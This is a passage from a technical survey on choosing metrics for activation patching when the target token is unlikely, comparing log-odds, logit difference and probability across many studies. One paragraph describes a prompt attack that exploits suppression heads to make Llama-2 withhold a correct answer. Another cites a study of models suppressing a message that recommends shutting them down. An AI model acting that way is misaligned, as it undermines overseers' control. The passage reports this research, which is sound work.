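Stolfo and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on this measure. In an appendix, they added the rise in the target's log-probability to the fall in the other answer's, which gives exactly the change in the logit difference between the two answers. This sum identified the same places in GPT-J: the first MLP layer at the numbers in the question, and attention and later MLP layers at the last token. The inflated ratio therefore affects the height of the peak more than the paper's main claim about where arithmetic happens.

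The summary statistic reduces the inflation further. It takes the logarithm of the effect plus 1 for each MLP layer and position, then measures the share of the total that comes from the later layers at the last token. In GPT-J, that share was 40.2% when the two questions had different answers and 4.4% when they had the same answer. The raw effects in the two settings would be hard to compare, because a shared answer is usually likely before the patch, so the denominator is not tiny. Using logarithms and shares makes the comparison more reasonable but does not remove the difference in baselines.

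*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) still used the measure after Zhang and Nanda's warning, to find the components and individual neurons behind arithmetic in four models, including Llama3-8B. The patching was in the noising direction, with activations from a second prompt patched into a prompt that the model answers correctly. Here the unlikely token is the second prompt's answer, and its probability before the patch is the denominator.

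Nikankin and colleagues then tested their selection with a different metric, based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit in Llama3-8B kept 96% of the model's performance on this metric. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for high performance. This is good evidence, independent of the inflated ratio, that the selected parts can do the task. It does not show that the ratio ranked them correctly, or that a neuron with twice the score matters twice as much.

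### Suppression measured in probability

The floor also limits what probability can show about instructions that suppress a word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied such instructions in the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts has an expected one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and a second version forbids that word. Rana measured the probability that the answer begins with the forbidden word in each version, and defined suppression as the drop between them. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's answer still contains the word when the model picks the most likely token at each step.

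| Probability without the instruction | Mean suppression in successes | Mean suppression in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.41 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Suppression cannot exceed the starting probability, so no success in the first row could have scored above 0.2, however strongly the instruction worked. A score of 0.02 could mean a fall from 0.021 to 0.001 (3.1 in log-odds) or from 0.19 to 0.17 (0.14 in log-odds). The average alone doesn't show which is more typical. Rana describes suppression in successes as large at every baseline, but in the lowest group this scale makes a large value impossible.

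Comparing successes with failures in the same group is safer because both have the same limits. Pooled over five such groups, suppression was 0.63 lower in failures. Rana points out that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the forbidden word to remain likely. The suppression of −0.41 is informative despite the low baseline because the probability had plenty of room to rise. In those 62 failures, forbidding the word raised its average probability to at least 0.41.

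Rana's patching results have the same limitation. On 250 prompts, Rana copied the residual stream from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. In layers 0 to 17, the average change in the target's probability was below 0.01, which Rana reports as no effect. But if the instruction has lowered a word's probability to 0.001, adding 2 to its logit raises that probability by only 0.006. Rana may well be right that early layers do little at this position, but the small changes in probability cannot rule out a moderate effect on the logits.

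In the successes, the effect was at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching the residual stream there reproduces the prediction made without the instruction. The 0.38 is therefore the whole average gap between the two runs, and the patch at layer 26 recovers a little under two thirds of it. The jump after layer 25 may be partly due to measuring in probability, because a steady rise in a token's logit makes its probability rise steeply once the token gets close to its competitors. Rana used logits to measure what each layer's attention and MLP outputs contribute, but reported the patching results only in probability.

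### The case for probability

Probability is still the natural measure of what a model will write. If a model samples from its full, unadjusted distribution, a token's probability is the rate at which it appears. Lowering a forbidden word's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 prevents 90 violations in 100 answers. Lowering another's from 0.02 to 0.0002 prevents about two, although the changes in log-odds are fairly similar, at 5.9 and 4.6. Someone who wants to know how well an instruction works in practice should care much more about the first change.

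Even this link depends on the sampling settings. Rana's samples came only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so a token with a small probability may never appear, and a patch that doubles its probability may not change the text.

Probabilities are also easy to add up, which helps when a task has many right answers. *Beyond Patching* reports probability differences where it describes raw logits as misleading, for example when neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary take a disproportionate share of the probability. For subject–verb agreement, it compares the total probability of singular verbs with that of plural verbs, using about 1,100 pairs. Comparing the logits of a single pair, such as "is" and "are", only approximates the comparison of totals.

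Summing logits is a poor substitute for summing probabilities. In the task about years, Zhang and Nanda's logit difference adds the logits of all later years and subtracts those of all earlier ones, so a year the model would almost never write counts as much as a likely one. The log of the ratio between the two total probabilities would avoid this without bringing back the floor at zero.

Probability can also give cleaner results. Zhang and Nanda patched a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python documentation. Under both kinds of corruption, probability highlighted only heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position. Earlier work had found that these heads move the right name into place. Logit difference highlighted more heads, including four negative ones under noise. The shorter list is easier to interpret, but it may leave out earlier heads that 3.0 and 3.6 depend on.

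Another advantage of probability and log-probability, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that they avoid a false positive that affects logit difference. A patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that pushes the output towards uniform lowers that answer's logit relative to the target's.

That needs a qualification for unlikely targets, because flattening the output can also raise a rare token's probability. In the invented vocabulary of 1,001 tokens, multiplying every logit by 0.8 raised the target's probability, and the increase was clear in log-probability. Measured in probability, this false effect is negligible, but so is the genuine effect of adding 2 to the target's own logit.

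## Log-probability and log-odds for suppressed answers

Log-probability and log-odds both take a logarithm, which removes the floor at zero, so a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.003 counts about as much as a fall from 0.3 to 0.03. For a token that stays rare, it hardly matters which one a researcher uses. The choice matters when a patch turns a rare token into a likely one or the reverse, as can happen when a model suppresses an answer it would otherwise give.

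### Where the two measures part

Log-odds exceeds log-probability by −log(1 − p), which is 0.001 when p is 0.001, 0.11 at 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99. Suppose a target starts at a probability of 0.001, and four successive patches each add 3 to its logit and change nothing else.

| Patch | Probability afterwards | Rise in log-probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.020 | 2.98 | 3 |
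| Second | 0.29 | 2.68 | 3 |
| Third | 0.89 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.994 | 0.11 | 3 |

All four patches have the same effect on the logits, but the first scores 27 times as high as the fourth on log-probability. Reversing the order would give the low score to a different patch. When components are restored cumulatively, their ranking by log-probability therefore depends partly on the order in which they are restored.

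In their forbidden-fact study, Wang and colleagues argue for log-odds on these grounds, using the rise from 99% to 99.9999% described earlier. They mistakenly pair that rise with a fall from 1% to 0.00001%, which divides the odds by about 100,000 instead of 10,000. The matching fall is from 1% to 0.0001%, which lowers log-odds by 9.22 and log-probability by 9.21. Their derivation also has one 9 too many in the odds of 99.9999%, which are 999,999 to 1. Neither slip affects the argument.

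Log-probability and log-odds are nearly equal when a token's probability is small, and some experiments stay in that range. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by filler text of varying length. They scored suppression as the log-probability of the forbidden word without the instruction minus its log-probability with it. A particular noun seldom has a large share of the probability in running text, so log-odds would probably have given much the same scores.

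Log-odds also takes more care to compute when the probability is near 1. Rana ran the main experiments on forbidden words in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. A probability of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1 in that format, which makes its log-odds infinite. Computing log-odds directly from the logits in higher precision avoids this, but it can't remove noise already in the logits. When Rana ran the same prompts in different batches, the next-token probability changed by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18. Around a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.18 is about 0.75 in log-odds, as large as many patching effects.

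### The forbidden-fact experiment

In each pair of prompts, the "competing" prompt forbids the correct answer and the "non-competing" prompt forbids a wrong one. Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if the model gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on the non-competing prompt and if forbidding that answer cut its odds at least 100-fold.

The average change in log-odds between the two prompts was −3.055 in base 10 (−7.03 in natural logarithms), which corresponds to a drop in the odds by a factor of about 1,135. The second filter raises the size of this average because it excludes pairs with a change smaller than 2. The average therefore shows how strong suppression is when it works, but gives little information about how often Llama-2 follows the instruction.

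To find the source of the suppression, the team split the final residual stream at the last position into its 1,057 terms. In the 7-billion-parameter model these are one embedding, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. They took one term at a time from the competing run and put it into the sum for the non-competing run, leaving the other 1,056 terms as they were. With L for the log-odds of the correct answer, the importance of component i is

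importance(i) = mean over prompt pairs of [L(non-competing run with term i swapped) − L(non-competing run)].

A strongly negative value means that a component suppresses the answer. Because the other terms stay fixed, the score measures only a component's direct contribution to the output. An early head that detected the conflict and activated later heads would score close to zero, even if it were essential.

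The team then swapped in the components cumulatively, starting with the most suppressive. It took 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLP layers), and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Swapping all 1,057 terms must reproduce the competing run's output exactly, because together they make up the whole sum. If 35 of them already reach that level, the effects of the other 1,022 roughly cancel out, though individual effects could still be sizeable in both directions.

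Log-probability would have been a poor metric for this experiment. The first filter ensures that the answer is likely before the patch, and log-probability changes least for a given change in log-odds when the answer is likely. Suppose a component lowers the answer's log-odds by 1 on two prompts, where the answer's initial probabilities are 0.99 and 0.55. Log-probability falls by 0.017 on the first and 0.57 on the second. An average over the set would mostly reflect the prompts on which the model was least sure of the answer.

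The 35 components were varied, and Wang and colleagues did not manage to reverse-engineer the whole circuit. Some of the heads suppress any word they attend to, and they can attend to the wrong one. The team exploited this by forbidding an unrelated word and describing the assistant as being "from California". The 7-billion-parameter model then stopped giving "California" as the state with the Golden Gate Bridge, although the prompt did not forbid it. The attack came from studying the highly ranked heads, so its success is some evidence, separate from the metric, that the ranking had found heads that matter.

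### Whether the effects add up

Wang and colleagues also defend log-odds with an argument from Bayes' rule. When someone updates a belief on independent pieces of evidence, each piece adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If components behave like independent evidence, the effects of patching them one at a time should sum to the effect of patching them together. This held only partly in the paper's check, where the sums fell short of the joint effects.

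If each swap changes only a term in the final sum, it doesn't affect any later layer's output, so later layers cannot explain the shortfall. The remaining possible causes are the final normalisation and the rivals' side of the log-odds. The rivals alone could produce such a gap. Suppose a substitute answer has 1% of the rivals' total probability, and two components each add 4 to its logit. Either component alone lowers the target's log-odds by 0.43, but the two together lower them by 3.43, because the substitute then has more probability than all the other rivals combined.

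The shortfall on log-probability could be far larger. If an answer starts at probability 0.99 and seven components each lower its log-odds by 1, their separate effects on log-probability sum to 0.12, while their joint effect is 2.48.

Whether effects add up depends on the scale. The same problem arises in epidemiology, where *Distributional interaction*, a paper on measuring disease risk, warns that odds ratios can make one factor seem to modify the effect of another when risk ratios do not. For example, suppose two patches each multiply a probability of 0.3 by 1.5 and together multiply it by 2.25. Their effects add exactly in log-probability, but in log-odds the separate effects sum to 1.29 and the joint effect is 1.58. A gap like this in log-odds is therefore weak evidence by itself that two components interact inside the network.

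Better evidence for additivity comes from a different kind of intervention. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, worked with personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is initially unlikely to adopt, such as a narcissistic one. They pushed the model towards each persona in two ways, by putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt and by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as

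log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the added vector, N is the number of examples, and the other four symbols are fitted constants. Across five personas, the model's predictions for vector strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. A steady push in log-odds appears in probability as a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau, so a researcher who looked only at probability might take the steep part for a sudden change in the mechanism.

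The additive pattern weakens at large strengths, where the vector's effect tapers off. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and in some models the vectors had no clear effect. The questions had only two possible answers, "Yes" and "No", so log-odds is nearly the same as the logit difference between them, and the result supports both metrics equally.

### What log-odds does not fix

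Log-odds doesn't flatten near certainty as log-probability does, but it shares the other weaknesses that Heimersheim and Nanda list for log-probability. It doesn't show whether a patch raised the answer, lowered its rivals, or raised a whole class of words that includes the answer.

Log-odds cannot help with rivals, as the slopes given earlier show. On both metrics, the slope for a rival's logit is p(j)/(1 − p) times the size of the slope for the target's logit. Log-odds stretches the scale where p is high, but for small changes it mixes the two mechanisms in the same proportion as log-probability.

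Log-odds also fails to separate suppression of one word from suppression of its whole class. Suppose "California" has a probability of 0.02 and all other state names share 0.03. A component that subtracts 2 from the logit of "California" alone lowers its log-odds by 2, while one that subtracts 2 from the logit of every state name lowers it by 1.97. No realistic experiment could use this score to tell whether a component suppresses a forbidden word or steers the model away from naming states at all. Measuring the logit difference between "California" and another state name would cancel the shared part.

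Log-probability and log-odds are both unaffected by a shift that is the same for every logit in the vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace (2024)*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives this as a reason to look at normalised probabilities as well as raw logits. It also notes that raw logits reveal components that demote an answer, which probabilities near zero can hide. Both metrics offer both benefits, as long as the shift applies to the whole vocabulary and not just a class of words.

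### When lowering the rivals is the mechanism

Heimersheim and Nanda note that log-probability also depends on rival answers, which may or may not be desirable. On the whole, they consider it a good metric because it matches an intuitive idea of good performance. This argument has some merit for a suppressed answer. If a component keeps Llama-2 from outputting "California" by promoting "San Francisco", it belongs in the explanation, and a metric that ignored it would miss part of the mechanism.

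Some components work mainly by lowering a rival answer's logit. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how Pythia models perform the indirect object task over the course of training. Early in training, these models prefer the repeated name to the correct one. In each fully trained model, they identified a head that helps by lowering the repeated name's logit. Copying that head's trained weights into the early version of the model recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement in logit difference over training, depending on model size.

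But this mechanism would barely change the log-odds in the early model, where both names are unlikely. In the 160-million-parameter version, the repeated name had an average probability of 0.0238 and the correct name 0.0118. If we treat these averages as the probabilities for a single prompt, eliminating the repeated name would raise the correct name's log-odds by only 0.024, because nearly all the competition comes from other words. The logit difference between the names would rise without limit as the repeated name's probability approached zero. The defence of log-odds therefore holds only for rivals that have a large share of the remaining probability, such as a dominant token or a substitute answer.

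To separate the two mechanisms, a researcher can look at the target's own logit alongside its log-odds. Rana's study of forbidden words did something close to this. It estimated how much each layer's output adds to the forbidden word's logit, holding the final normalisation fixed. On prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the last MLP layer added 9.7 logits when the instruction worked and 12.4 when it failed. Attention in the same layer subtracted 1.2 logits when the instruction worked and 0.8 when it failed. These figures are contributions to the word's own logit, so changes in competing tokens' logits cannot explain the difference.

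### Odds ratios for rare behaviour

Researchers who study models' behaviour rather than their internals have a similar preference. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 features of a situation affect how often 23 models take actions their users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. Such behaviour is often rare, and they argue that differences in percentage points misrepresent changes in it. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is a much larger relative change.

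They use odds ratios instead. On this scale, rises from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are all roughly equal, because each about doubles the odds. Log-probability also scores the first two rises equally, but it scores the rise from 1% to 2% about 34 times as high as the one from 96% to 98%. The same argument is a reason to compare patching effects across different baselines in log-odds. It has no bearing on whether components combine additively, because the study varied the models' circumstances and did not change their activations.

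If a behaviour never occurs in a sample, its estimated log-odds is minus infinity. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction (2026)*, which compares models' predictions with the words people use to complete sentences, adds a small smoothing constant before converting probabilities to log-odds. A patching study that works from the logits needs no such constant, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

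Odds ratios are easy to misread as risk ratios when an outcome is common. *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*, a tutorial for medical researchers, compares hospital readmissions after two procedures. If 15 of 200 patients return after one and 10 of 200 after the other, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is nearly the same. If 150 and 100 patients return instead, the risk ratio is still 1.5 but the odds ratio is 3. The forbidden-fact result can be misread in the same way, because a 1,000-fold cut in the odds of an answer that starts at 96% makes the model only about 41 times less likely to give it.

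## Logit difference and the choice of comparison token

Log-odds weights each other token by its share of the remaining probability, so it gives little information about how the target compares with any particular one. Logit difference compares the target with one token that the researcher chooses. It works as well for rare tokens as for common ones, but an unlikely target often has no obvious comparison token.

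### Why logit difference works at any probability

The softmax normaliser cancels in a logit difference, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. It is 2.08 for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and also for 0.0008 and 0.0001. A patch that doubles the ratio adds 0.69 in either case.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on patching only part of an activation, describes the logit difference in the indirect object task as the log-odds between the two names. This equals the log-odds of the target against all other tokens only when the two names' probabilities sum to 1.

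Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference mainly because the residual stream is additive. Each logit is a dot product of the residual stream with one column of the unembedding matrix, so the difference between two logits is a dot product with the difference between their columns, which is a fixed direction. The logit difference is therefore a sum with one term per component. Researchers can compute each term separately, a technique called direct logit attribution.

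A component can easily add 1 to such a sum, but to multiply the sum by 1.5, it would have to adjust its output based on what the other components contribute.

The argument has limits, some of which Heimersheim and Nanda state. The final normalisation has a small effect, and some components, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, respond to what earlier ones already predict. Other components compensate for missing ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of this kind of self-repair, for the estimate that backups replace about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a component that adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.3.

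Self-repair affects every metric that depends on the output, so it is not a reason to prefer another such metric over logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since each takes little compute once the forward pass is done, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Their advice is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

### One target, several questions

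Social scientists have observed that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is called the fact and Q the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This explains why Elmo drank instead of not drinking, but not why he chose water over tea. In a logit difference, the target token is the fact and the comparison token is the foil.

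*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) showed that the explanation of a language model's prediction depends on the foil, the token the prediction is compared with. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking", and measured how much each input word contributed. The word "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured it over "walking". Without a foil, explanation methods of this kind usually give most weight to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not which verb.

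In the same study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They scored 61.4% with no explanation. Adding a foil to the explanations raised accuracy slightly, from 64.0% to 65.6% with one method and from 63.1% to 64.6% with another.

Another of their experiments is more useful for choosing a comparison token. They paired common target words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils that produced similar explanations. For the target "black", one group consisted mainly of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "Italian". For "he", the female pronouns formed a group. This suggests that the class of the comparison token matters more than the choice of token within that class. However, the experiment measured the influence of input words, and nobody has shown that the same grouping holds for patched components.

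### Four kinds of comparison token

The dominant token is a natural comparison token for finding out what keeps the model from producing the target. In the earlier example, "No" rises from 0.001 to 0.008 while "Yes" stays near 0.98, so their logit difference rises from −6.9 to −4.8. A component that lowers the "Yes" logit raises this difference by the same amount.

The drawback is that such a component may have nothing to do with "No" in particular. In the invented vocabulary of 1,001 tokens, subtracting 2 from the dominant token's logit raised this difference by 2, and it would have done the same with any of the other 999 rare tokens in place of "No". Comparing against the dominant token also adds little to what log-odds already shows.

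Most patching studies use the corrupted prompt's answer as the comparison token, such as "Rome" when the target is "Paris". *Beyond Patching* expects the logit difference to be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one, and treats the distance between the two values as the size of the signal. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close nested parentheses, keeps a corrupted prompt only if the model gives the corrupted answer a higher logit than the clean answer on that prompt. Both tokens can be unlikely even when these conditions hold, because the conditions only compare the two logits with each other.

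This comparison shows only what differs between the two prompts. In the invented example, the patch that added 2 to the logits of both the target and the comparison token scored zero. In the indirect object task, the same cancellation removes the effect of components that promote names in general, which is usually what researchers want. It is less helpful when they want to explain why "Mary" has any chance of appearing in a context where names are rare.

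The corrupted prompt's answer may also not give a separate comparison token. In the "No" and "Yes" example, both prompts have the same answer, so this choice is the dominant token again.

A researcher can compare the target with an equally unlikely word of the same class to learn what favours the target over similar words. If the target is "California", for example, the comparison token could be another state name. The logit difference between the two is unaffected by a fall in the dominant token's logit, but it also does not detect anything that raises the whole class equally.

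The logit difference also depends on a second word, which the researcher may know little about. A component that lowers the logit of "Texas" by 1 scores the same as one that raises the logit of "California" by 1. The two words should also be about equally common in ordinary text, because some components raise or lower the logits of rare words as a group.

Averaging over several peers reduces the influence of each. With ten peers, a component that lowers one of them by 1 scores only 0.1. The patch that raised the target and one peer by 2 would score 1.8 if that peer were among the ten, instead of zero.

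For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. The paper's reason is that some components support the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits, which the correct answer's logit alone would not show. Because the mean includes the correct answer, the result is exactly three quarters of the difference between the correct answer's logit and the mean logit of the wrong answers. This constant factor does not affect how components rank.

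An average of the peers' logits doesn't show which ones changed, and it gives unlikely words as much weight as likely ones, as the summed logits did in the task about years. The log of the peers' total probability avoids the equal weighting, but if one peer is much more likely than the rest, the score is almost a comparison with that peer alone.

### Damage that looks like recovery

Logit difference can rise because the target token's logit rises or because the comparison token's logit falls. The second case includes the false positive that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about, in which a patch merely damages the model. The size of this false positive depends on how strongly the corrupted run favours the comparison token.

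Suppose the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. A patch that destroys all information about the next token, leaving every token equally likely, brings the difference to 0. Its recovery score is 0.5, although it has restored nothing.

The error can be far larger when the target is unlikely in both runs. The logit difference between "No" and "Yes" is -6.9 in the corrupted run and only 2.08 higher in the clean run. Complete destruction would bring the difference to zero and give a recovery score of 3.3, more than three times the score for full restoration. Even a mild disturbance that shrinks every logit by 10% would raise the difference by 0.69 and score 0.33. A researcher could easily mistake a component with that effect for an important part of the mechanism.

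How a paper normalises its scores affects how damage appears. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the fraction by which a patch reduces the original logit difference between the two names. On that scale, a uniform output scores 100%, and only scores above 100% mean the model now prefers the other name.

A comparison token with about the same probability as the target largely avoids this false positive, because shrinking two equal logits by the same factor leaves them equal. The false positive comes from comparing the target with a token that is highly probable in the corrupted run, such as the dominant token or, in most designs, the corrupted prompt's answer.

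Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. For an unlikely target, the logits are the better check, because damage also raises a rare token's log-probability. In the invented example, shrinking the logits by a fifth changes the target's logit by only 0.002, measured from the average over the vocabulary, while the dominant token's logit falls by 1.8. The whole improvement therefore came from the dominant token.

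*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference and, separately, the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers in a denoising experiment on 160 prompt pairs. It divides each log-probability by its own gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Full restoration scores 1 for the clean answer and −1 for the corrupted one. The signs show the direction of each change, but because the divisors differ, the two scores no longer add up to the change in logit difference.

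A fall in the comparison token's logit could still come from either general damage or a component that suppresses that word in particular. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that helps separate these two causes. The paper studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan".

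The team added noise to the subject of each sentence. Noise doesn't imply a different correct answer, so they used a false answer from the dataset as the comparison token. They kept facts for which the true answer's logit was at least 1 above the false answer's in the clean run and the noise reduced this difference by at least 0.5. A fact could meet both conditions even if its true answer was unlikely.

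In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the contribution of one expert in layer 44 raised the logit difference by an average of 0.463 over 128 facts. The true answer's logit rose by 0.394 and the false answer's fell by 0.069, so about 85% of the effect came from the true answer. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact lowered the logit difference by 0.032. General damage would probably have raised it in both cases, so this is good evidence that the expert carries information about the specific fact.

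The true answer grew more likely in 67% of cases but never became the model's top choice. Lu and colleagues also note that they used only one false answer per fact. Comparing "Virginia" with "Milan" cancels a general preference for places, but a component that favours any American place over an Italian one would still get full credit.

### Pairs in which both words may be unlikely

Comparing two words by the ratio of their probabilities predates most of the patching literature. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype by the probability of the pronoun that fits it.

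| Prompt | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Most of the probability after "The nurse said that" goes to other words, which the ratio doesn't include. Vig and colleagues define the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" as the ratio for "man" divided by the ratio for "nurse", minus 1. The total effect here is 92.6. They measure the effect of a neuron or attention head in the same way, after setting it to its value from the other prompt.

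The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference, which rises by about 4.5 between these prompts. Without the logarithm, the scale is lopsided and large ratios dominate averages, as in the arithmetic studies. In GPT-2 small, the mean total effect was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male. The logarithms of the two average ratios are about 4.9 and 2.8, a much smaller contrast.

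Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures. One rescales the two pronouns' probabilities to sum to 1, which gives "he" a probability of 12% after "nurse" and 93% after "man". The overall patterns were similar, although the effects looked less concentrated in a few components. This suggests that the overall patterns don't depend on the formula, but all four measures compare the same two words, so the test does not show whether a different comparison word would have changed the results.

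The paper also examines "they" as a gender-neutral pronoun. In a small version of GPT-2, the probability of "they" after "The X said that" was between 0.2% and 4.2%, depending on the profession. Some of that probability may belong to the plural "they", referring to other people. The model's output doesn't separate the two uses, so choosing a different comparison token would not remove the ambiguity.

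Recent studies of syntax use the log-odds ratio from *CausalGym*. Let y be the right continuation of the original sentence and y′ that of the sentence that supplies the patch. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it,

score = log(P(y)/P(y′)) − log(P*(y)/P*(y′)).

This metric is the amount by which the patch lowers the logit difference between y and y′, not divided by the gap between the two prompts. It is zero when the patch doesn't change the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

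Desai and Nair (2026) used this score in *Filling in the Mechanisms* to study how a small model learns sentences such as "Who did the teacher like?", where the object of the verb has moved to the front. They intervened along one learned direction in the activations and compared a punctuation mark with a pronoun. Based on *CausalGym*'s results, they treat scores near 0 as little or no effect, 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate, and above 8 as strong. For questions, the score reached 10.6 after the model had trained on 100 million tokens.

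A score of 8 means the odds between the two words changed by a factor of about 3,000. Such thresholds suit word pairs whose odds differ greatly between the two prompts, but not small shifts in an unlikely token. In the example with "No" and "Yes", a patch that completely restored the clean output would score only 2.1.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) changes the score for words with no fixed alternative, such as "any" and "ever". These words usually need a context such as a negation or a question, so "any" fits after "No student has liked" but not after "The student has liked". Kumon and Yanaka argue that whether "any" is allowed has little to do with which other word might replace it. They therefore drop the comparison word and compare the probability of "any" in the two sentences, before and after patching in each direction.

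Rearranging their formula shows that the score is the sum of two changes in log-probability: the rise for "any" when activations from the sentence that allows it are patched into the other sentence, and the fall when the patch goes the opposite way. The score combines denoising and noising, but it has the same weakness as log-probability, since lowering the logit of a dominant rival token raises the score.

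For sentences with a moved object, Kumon and Yanaka used each pair of continuations in both orders and proved that the total then equals the original log-odds ratio. In Pythia 1B, they found that attention heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out across seven such constructions, but they found no comparable shared mechanism across eight constructions with "any" and "ever". They suggest that these words require the model to combine syntax with meaning in ways that vary by construction. The difference in metric could also contribute, because the score for "any" and "ever" includes changes in rival words that may differ between constructions. Repeating the analysis with "some" as the comparison word would help settle this.

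### When no comparison token is obvious

One option is to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary from the target's logit. *The Hydra Effect* uses this mean-centred logit to measure how replacing a layer's output affects the model's top token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, also centres its logits before comparing them. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, centres logits by default.

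Centring removes the arbitrary constant that makes raw logits hard to interpret. In the invented example, lowering the dominant token's logit by 2 changes the target's centred logit by only 0.002. Raising the logits of the target and one peer by 2 each changes it by almost 2, even though the logit difference between those two tokens stays the same.

In a real vocabulary, though, most of the tokens in the average make no sense in the context. A component that promotes all nouns, or all state names, would raise the target's centred logit even if it didn't favour the target over the other tokens in that group. Shrinking every logit can also lower the centred logit of a target that is unlikely but still well above the average. If the target's centred logit starts at 5, multiplying all logits by 0.8 reduces it by 1, although the target's probability may rise.

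It is more informative to use the centred logit alongside the target's logit differences from several plausible peers, keeping the individual scores as well as their average. A component that scores highly against every peer probably favours the target, but a high score against only one may come from a change in that peer's logit. Adding the dominant token as a comparison shows whether the component also brings the target closer to being the model's top prediction.

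Normalised probabilities contain information that these differences lack. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* treats logits and probabilities as complementary and reports patching results on both scales. Probabilities show how the answers compare with the rest of the vocabulary, which determines what the model writes when it always picks the top token. They are also easier to compare between models whose logits have different scales. When the target is unlikely, a patch can add 3 to the logit difference by raising the target's probability from 0.0001 to 0.002 while a peer's probability stays at 0.0001. The probabilities show that the target has become twenty times as likely but that the model will still almost never produce it.

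## Components that shift all unlikely tokens together

A patch can make an unlikely target more likely without affecting anything specific to that token. Multiplying every logit by 0.8 did this in the invented example, and some neurons in trained models have nearly the same effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two kinds of neuron that regulate how confident a model's predictions are. Entropy neurons bring all the logits closer together or spread them apart, while token frequency neurons push the output towards or away from common words. Either kind can get a high patching score when the target is unlikely.

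### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons whose vector is unusually long but changes all the logits by nearly the same amount. Equal changes cancel in the softmax, so these neurons appear to do nothing. But training penalises large weights, so a model would be unlikely to keep such long vectors if they were useless.

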